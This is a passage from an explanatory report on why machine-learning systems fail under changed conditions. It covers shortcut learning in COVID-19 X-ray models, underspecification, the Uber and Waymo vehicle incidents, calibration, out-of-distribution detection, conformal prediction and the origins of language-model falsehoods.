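In 2020, many research teams reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee traced most of this apparent skill to shortcuts.

The team trained networks as the earlier teams had, taking the two classes from different sources. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at one American hospital. The positive images came from 408 X-rays of 262 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The team built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with negatives from a collection of 96,270 images at one hospital and positives from a collection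 of 1,596 images at several.

The networks performed very well on held-out images from the first dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the other dataset, even though both classes in the Spanish data came from a single region.

A fall like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so differing definitions of "positive" do not explain it.

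To find the cues, the researchers then mapped the pixels that most influenced the network's output. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the negative image's odds more than the letters had, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much.

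Testing at a second hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could read a patient's sex from an X-ray and could still do so at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on sex will keep some of its score at the second. The team concludes that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this from the half of the performance that was lost and from the existence of cues that carry over, so it is a reasonable estimate but not a measurement.

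The evidence suggests that better data is the more effective remedy. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that new network designs had a limited effect and better data a "very sizable" one. His team recommends that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The tests covered only particular shortcuts, so those three collections may contain others. The failure is still intrinsic only in the weak sense, because better data can reduce it.

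### Underspecification

In the X-ray data the wrong cue was easier to learn than the disease. A model can also end up with a wrong cue by chance, when a better one fits the data equally well. Suppose turret and background agree in every training image. Code each as +1 when it indicates type A and −1 when it indicates type B, and let the model compute

score = *w*₁ × turret + *w*₂ × background

with a positive score meaning type A. Turret and background are always equal in training, so the score depends only on *w*₁ + *w*₂. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly the same outputs as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, on the training set and on any test set from the same two bases. After the vehicles swap bases, the score becomes (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × turret. The model with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then gets every vehicle right, and the model with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gets every vehicle wrong.

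In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect this, they trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed almost constant.

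The researchers then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test set does not cover. Some compared performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others changed the distribution, for example by adding noise to the images, or altered one input at a time to see whether the output changed when it should not. For one test, they trained 50 copies of a standard image network. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet and more than 2 points on pixelated versions of the images. They also found that stress-test results depended on the seed in medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

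The spread between copies matters because every copy should fail in the same way if the training data simply rewarded the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure and illustrate it with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so removing it would lower accuracy on the test set. An underspecified model can in principle switch to the better cue without losing that accuracy. But the developers need evidence beyond the test score to know which model they have, and they need it again each time they retrain.

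### Why rare cases stay poorly learned

Images that would expose a shortcut are often rare, and models also learn rare cases badly because they see few examples of them. Data from roads, hospitals and battlefields are usually long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of case are very common and a huge number are each rare. In *n* random examples, a kind with frequency *q* appears about *nq* times and is missing with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A scene that occurs once in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million examples. The average loss also weights each kind by its frequency, so a model that fails completely on 0.1% of cases loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

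More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Suppose driving consists of a million kinds of scene, that the *k*-th most common kind occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*k*, and that a model needs 100 examples of a kind to handle it. A million random examples then cover the scenes that make up 49% of driving. Ten million cover 65%, and 100 million cover 81%, so each tenfold increase in data adds 16 percentage points. Real models do better because they apply what they learn from one kind of scene to similar ones, and developers can seek out or simulate rare cases.

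An operator can also keep the system away from conditions it handles badly. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2026).

### The Uber crash in Tempe

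In a self-driving car, a classifier's output passes through several stages before the car brakes or steers, and engineers decide how those stages handle an uncertain classification. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Academies cite the crash as an example of a fatal perception error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, gave a fuller account in its 2019 final report.

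The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian.

The NTSB also found design decisions that made this error deadly. Uber's system did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier track, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. When it detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

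The sensors first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 110 m away. At about 44 mph, the car needed roughly 28 m to stop under firm braking. Even with the same faulty classifier, a system that braked for any object moving into the car's lane could have stopped the car in time. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

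### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. In a statement carried by ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, which would mean the car lacked the information it needed.

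Waymo gave a different cause for the broader pattern when it recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that had detected the bus and were stopped or stopping for it. The software also had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. That feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly determined that some cars were blocking the bus, and they drove on.

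The cars made a prediction error, which led to a traffic violation because the software was designed to prioritize clearing the way over waiting for the stop arm to fold. The filing doesn't suggest that the software relied on a shortcut like the one in the background example. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November, but violations continued. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that updates were in place, though some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January the count had reached 23 in Austin, with nine more in Atlanta.

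One of the January incidents had yet another cause, a remote assistant's error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The software had abstained as intended, by referring an uncertain case to a person. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

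In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. This does not show that the update made matters worse, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the update and the period afterwards was much longer. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations undercount the problem, since the first known incident in Waymo's recall filing did not lead to one.

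Investigators cannot always tell whether a failure came from perception or from design. In another recall, which concerned freeway construction zones, Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone.

### Language models and the wording of a task

Some phrasings and some versions of a task are far more common than others in a language model's training data, and this can affect the model's accuracy even when the logic of the task stays the same. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to decode messages written in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones of equal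 difficulty, such as multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, compared with multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

Mirzadeh and colleagues did something similar with school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 problems into templates and varied the names and numbers, and the accuracy of most models fell. Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more. When a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five. On problems with such details, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, and by about 65 points for the worst-affected model.

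Reasoning models have narrowed these gaps but not closed them. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely, far better than GPT-4 on both. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues made small edits to hard competition problems so that the usual solution method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 13 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, though part of that drop may be because the edited problems were harder. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by about 9 points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for OpenAI's o3-mini, and 38 for Llama 3.3, which does not reason at length.

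All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't reliably indicate how models from late 2026 perform. A hospital can still use the method to test whether a current model's answers depend on wording, by giving it the same case in several phrasings and counting how often the answer changes.

### Can developers train for invariant cues?

One proposed remedy is to train models to use only cues whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. Suppose developers collect images in two regions. The background correctly indicates vehicle type in 98% of images in one region and 90% in the other, while vehicle length does so in 84% of images in both. A training method that penalises cues whose reliability varies between regions would drop the background and keep the length.

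Arjovsky and colleagues tested this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label in 80% to 90% of training images but 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 17% with ordinary training and 67% with their method, close to the 73% achieved by a model given the images without colour.

There is also good evidence that networks often learn the right cue alongside the wrong one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land. After ordinary training, they refitted only the last layer on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to 93%.

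The record outside such constructed cases is weaker. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many methods on seven datasets, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the same year that, even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimisation can fail unless there are more training environments than misleading features. A battlefield classifier may face many misleading features but have data from only two or three theatres.

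In the first X-ray dataset, every positive came from one source and every negative from another. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular family of methods, which makes a model ignore where an image came from, cannot work on this dataset, because ignoring the source would also mean ignoring the diagnosis. These methods need positives and negatives from the same source.

Dropping a shortcut can also lower accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found that an underspecified model can use better cues without losing test accuracy. But in the structural case, an army that switches from background to length loses 14 points of accuracy wherever the old pattern holds. The switch improves overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of the vehicles the army encounters are in places where the pattern has reversed, and the training data contain no information about how likely that is.

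## Why models are confident when they are wrong

The vehicle classifier that learned to rely on the background assigns 98% probability to every answer. That figure is accurate while the vehicles are at their original bases. After the vehicles swap bases, the classifier is right only 2% of the time, but its confidence is still 98%. A model computes its confidence from the same parameters as its answer, so a flaw in what it learned usually distorts both.

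### A score among known classes

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes first computes one number per class, called a logit and written *z*ₖ for class *k*. The softmax function then converts the logits into confidences:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax divides by a sum over all the classes, so the confidences always add up to 1. Only the differences between logits matter. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give the first class a confidence of 88%, and so do logits of −40 and −42. The formula has no output for "none of these", and it discards any sign that every class fits badly.

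In the classifier that uses only length, the logit for type B exceeds the logit for type A by 4 × (length − 6.5), which gives the 73% confidence in type A at 6.25 m. If a 12 m lorry drives past, the difference is 22, and the classifier reports type B with 99.99999997% confidence. The lorry is ten standard deviations longer than the average type B vehicle, but it is twelve longer than the average type A, and softmax compares only these two types. This is still the best possible classifier for its training distribution. If every vehicle were type A or type B, the confidence would be correct.

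*Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (Bosco, 2026) describes a closed-set setting, where classification relies on the implicit assumption that every input belongs to a known class. A talk published by Snorkel AI gives a driving example in which a model trained without any examples of helicopters labelled one a truck with high confidence. Developers can add an "other" class, but it needs training examples, and they can't collect examples of things they haven't thought of.

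### Why confidence can grow with distance from the data

The lorry gets a higher confidence than any ordinary vehicle because the logit difference rises linearly with length and never levels off. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of neural networks behaves the same way.

These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The points where some unit switches on or off divide the space of the network's possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant.

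Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class *k* is

*z*ₖ(α*x*) = α*s*ₖ + *a*ₖ

where the slope *s*ₖ depends on the direction of travel. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α, so its softmax confidence approaches 1.

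The proof assumes that no two classes share the same linear part within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It excludes directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, but these make up a negligible share of all directions. In practice, the most important condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also does not cover the many current networks that use smooth units and rescale their internal signals.

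Experiments suggest that image networks of this type have the problem anyway. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled them up until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid range of pixel values, more than 98% still received a confidence above 95%.

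Dividing the logits by a constant does not prevent this, because the margin still grows with α. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the confidence is high. Hein and colleagues call the problem inherent in the architecture, so it is intrinsic only in the weak sense. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, give every class nearly the same confidence far from the data.

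### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this means that

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*

so that 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Nobody can check this at every value of *p* with a finite test set. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

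ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here are 1,000 invented predictions.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 216 | 72% | 8 points |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 522 | 87% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.6 percentage points. If the Air Force target recogniser had an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 25%, its ECE would be at least 65 percentage points.

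A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If two vehicle types are equally common, a model that always assigns 50% to type A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator tell them apart. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. A classifier with a constant confidence of 90% has an ECE of zero if it is right 99% of the time by day and 81% at night, with equal numbers of each. Operators who relied on that confidence at night would see nearly twice as many errors as they expected.

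### Recalibration, and what shift does to it

Guo and colleagues brought the problem wide attention in 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

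Guo and colleagues explain this overconfidence through the training loss. Once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Going from 90% to 99% on a correct answer cuts the loss from 0.11 to 0.01. The extra confidence carries over to new images, including the ones the network gets wrong. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic loss on the same images worsened. They found that depth, width and some common training choices were associated with poor calibration, but did not claim to have established the cause.

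The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number *T*, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out examples. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidences without changing any answer. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, but the held-out examples came from the training distribution. For the 12 m lorry, a *T* of 2 lowers the confidence only to 99.998%.

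Two years later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested such corrections under covariate shift. The study applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the test images, at five intensities per kind. The table gives the ECE for the median distortion and for the 75th percentile, where three-quarters of distortions produced a lower ECE.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
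|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much less as the distortion grew. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers randomly replaced some input categories, temperature scaling made calibration worse than it was without any correction.

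An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. It did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Ensembles help with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model and which more data can sometimes reduce (Vischia, 2025). The networks agree where training data are plentiful but tend to differ where data are scarce, so averaging lowers the confidence there. But if the training data reward a shortcut, every network will tend to learn it, and averaging will not correct it. *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, a Sandia National Laboratories report by Doak and Darling, points out that most methods for estimating uncertainty also learn from data and so have the same gaps as the models they check.

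### Are newer models better calibrated?

For photographs from the web, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found, with some complications, that the best image models of its time were well calibrated even when the test data differed from the training data. Newer or more accurate models did not tend to be worse calibrated than older ones.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that a still newer group of image models is underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but had an ECE of 9.4% because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6%. When the researchers distorted the images, the uncorrected ECE of these newer models fell, partly because distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset the initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence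 beforehand can therefore leave a model overconfident on distorted images. For EVA, another of the newer models, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 3.4 points at the highest level of distortion.

This robustness did not fully carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted some of these models to skin images. When the images were distorted, the ECE rose as accuracy fell, as it had in older models. They attribute the robustness on web photographs to pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. Few medical or military tasks have that much similar data available.

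Results are worse for satellite imagery, which matters more for intelligence analysis. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, by fitting a small classifier on top of each. On clear colour images, ECE was 2.3% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial data and 2.4% for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under fairly heavy simulated cloud, it rose to 44% and 25% respectively, so pretraining on the right kind of image made overconfidence under cloud worse. No model should be expected to classify ground that is completely hidden by cloud, but a calibrated model would report low confidence.

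Temperature scaling and ensembles could not offset the damage. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the expected calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on satellite-image models and found that none reported a calibration measure, so a buyer who relied on that literature would have had no warning.

Researchers are still improving the training itself. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method with lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of image distortion, and a similar gain for a language model tested on unfamiliar question sets. These results are useful progress, but they don't bound the error in untested conditions.

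### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model's confidence cannot be trusted on unfamiliar inputs, one could try to detect those inputs and keep the model from answering. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a defence research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on this with the Pentagon, and the two set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of a diagnostic system for battlefield injuries that confidently recommends the standard treatment when presented with a new type of wound.

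An out-of-distribution detector computes a single score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors use one of a few kinds of score.

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag those on which the classifier's highest softmax confidence is low. Hein and colleagues tested this with a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Their CIFAR-10 network also accepted 78% of photographs of house numbers and 72% of images from CIFAR-100, none of which belonged to its classes. They then trained the network to give low confidence on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The share of house numbers accepted fell to 12%, but the share of CIFAR-100 images stayed at 71%. The training helped with images very unlike the familiar ones but hardly at all with similar-looking photographs of other things, which are the more likely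 problem for a target recogniser.

**Energy.** *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax throws away:

energy = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A high energy means that all the logits are low, so no class fits well. Suppose the length classifier computes its logits as −2 × (length − 6)² and −2 × (length − 7)². A 7 m vehicle then has an energy of −0.1 and the 12 m lorry has an energy of 50, so a detector would easily flag the lorry. But ordinary training does not determine the overall level of the logits. The classifier could instead use logits of 0 and 4 × (length − 6.5), with the same confidences and training loss. The 7 m vehicle would then have an energy of −2.1 and the lorry −22, so the lorry would look more familiar than any real type B. The energy score often performs better than confidence on standard image tests,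 but developers need to check that it works for their own network.

**Distance.** A third kind of detector measures how far an input lies from the training examples, usually by comparing features that a network computes. The lorry is 5 m longer than the average type B vehicle, so any sensible distance threshold would catch it. DataEval's *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a guide for engineers who test machine-learning systems, demonstrates a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training examples. The guide also covers networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on the assumption that they will rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

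None of these scores would help much after the two vehicle types swap bases. Type A vehicles in the desert are rare but present in the training data, and each new image looks like many of the training images. Under a pure concept shift, the image contains nothing unusual to detect.

### When can detection be learned at all?

Detectors learn from familiar inputs but have to work on unfamiliar ones, of which they may have no examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when this is possible, extending a theorem that Fang and colleagues published in 2022. In this theory, a learner succeeds if its error approaches the lowest achievable level as the number of familiar examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

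Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs requires, roughly, that a single rule can be as good as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the army's classifier may meet a third type of vehicle. If that type is 12 m long, a rule that rejects everything over 9 m meets the requirement. If it is 6.2 m long, no single rule can, because the best rule for familiar vehicles accepts that length and the best rule for unfamiliar ones rejects it. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which case it faces. Detection is therefore impossible to learn when the theory allows unfamiliar inputs to be anything, including things that look like familiar ones.

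Fang also proves that detection is learnable under some narrower conditions and argues that practical problems may satisfy them. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Much of the pessimism comes from requiring uniform learnability, which means that one sample size must be enough for every problem in the class. If the required sample size may differ from problem to problem, several of the negative results become positive. This is an improvement, but a non-uniform guarantee is less useful to developers because they can't tell in advance how many examples their own problem needs.

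Under either definition, no detector can pick out a new type of vehicle that looks the same to the sensor as a familiar one.

### Answering fewer cases

In selective prediction, a model answers a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. For the length classifier on its training distribution, coverage and selective error rate trade off as follows.

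| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.9% |
| 73% | 76% | 8.8% |
| 88% | 52% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 31% | 2.0% |

Developers can choose the threshold from labelled test cases even when the confidence values are poorly calibrated and too high, as long as confidence ranks the cases correctly. But a person still has to handle the cases below the threshold, and at the strictest threshold those are more than two-thirds of the vehicles.

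When conditions change, the effect of an abstention threshold depends on where the new inputs fall. In the region where all vehicles measure between 6.25 and 6.75 m, the classifier's error rate rises to 38%. With a threshold of 73%, it abstains on all of them. This is the right response, and it requires no information about the shift because the classifier's confidence is already low for these inputs.

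Suppose instead that one vehicle in ten is a 12 m lorry. The classifier is almost 100% confident when it labels a lorry, so the lorries pass every threshold. Without abstention, 24% of its answers are wrong. With the 95% threshold, 28% are wrong, because the classifier abstains mostly on real type A and type B vehicles and still labels the lorries.

Real systems also fail this way. In the satellite study, Lehmann and colleagues found that at the highest level of cloud the models still gave an answer in almost every case, with an average accuracy of 15%. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Ensembles still separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single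 network did, so abstention was still somewhat useful, but operators could not have relied on the error rate measured beforehand.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels rather than a single label, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. The usual procedure for a target of 90% is as follows.

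1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the true label. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 cases this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score would not exceed the threshold.

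The guarantee comes from a counting argument that makes no assumption about the model. It requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is at least 90%. Whenever it is, the set contains the true label.

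For the length classifier, the threshold works out so that the set includes every type with a confidence of at least 36%. Vehicles within about 14 cm of the cut get both labels, which is 14% of vehicles, and the rest get one. Overall, 90% of the sets contain the true type. (The literature calls this share coverage as well, though it has nothing to do with the share of cases that a selective classifier answers.)

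The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all cases. If launchers make up one vehicle in a hundred, the guarantee can hold even if the set omits the correct label for every launcher. Developers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, but they need enough labelled examples of launchers.

A shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds, though the harm depends on the shift, as it does for abstention. Among vehicles between 6.25 and 6.75 m long, the share of sets that contain the true type drops only to about 86%, and more than half of the sets contain both labels, so the operator can see that the task has become harder. A 12 m lorry gets a set containing only type B. If one vehicle in ten is such a lorry, the share of correct sets falls from 90% to 81%. Lowering the threshold cannot fix this, because neither label is right for the lorry.

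Statisticians have extended the method to some kinds of shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This requires developers to know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and it cannot help with inputs that never occurred in the calibration data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) adjusts the threshold after each case, widening the sets after a miss and narrowing them slightly after a success. Over time, the miss rate approaches the target even if the distribution keeps changing, as long as the true label is always among the options. But the adjustment requires the true label of each case soon after the prediction. A hospital often has it within days, but an army may never find out what most of the vehicles it classified were.

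## Why language models state falsehoods

The length classifier labels a 12 m lorry as type B because it has no output for "neither". A language model can always output "I don't know", yet it often makes up an answer instead. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described an investment fund traded in New York. All three were wrong. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

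Kalai and colleagues argue that language models state falsehoods because pretraining produces a base model that makes some errors even when its training text contains none, and because the tests developers use to choose between later versions reward guessing.

### From judging statements to generating them

The proof of the first step turns a language model into a classifier. It splits a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. The classifier must decide whether a given text is valid. Half of the test cases are drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn from *E*, with each error equally likely. Any language model can do this task if a text counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors.

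Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Generation error is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test cases, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects, and their probability under the training distribution is twice their share of the test cases. The model's total probability below the threshold is within δ of the training distribution's. Valid texts account for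 at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total, because there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest of the model's probability below the threshold falls on errors.

A birthday example shows how to calculate the bound. Suppose every text has the form "X was born on 3 May", each person comes up equally often, and the model has learned the right date for 80% of people. For everyone else, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date's probability is then just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. It misjudges 20% of the valid cases and none of the errors, and because the two groups have equal weight, its classification error is 10%. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and δ is zero, so the bound is 20% − 1/364 = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

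The bound is much weaker when there are few possible wrong answers. For yes-or-no questions, |*V*|/|*E*| is 1 and the formula gives no useful bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple choice.

### Why pretraining does not teach a model to abstain

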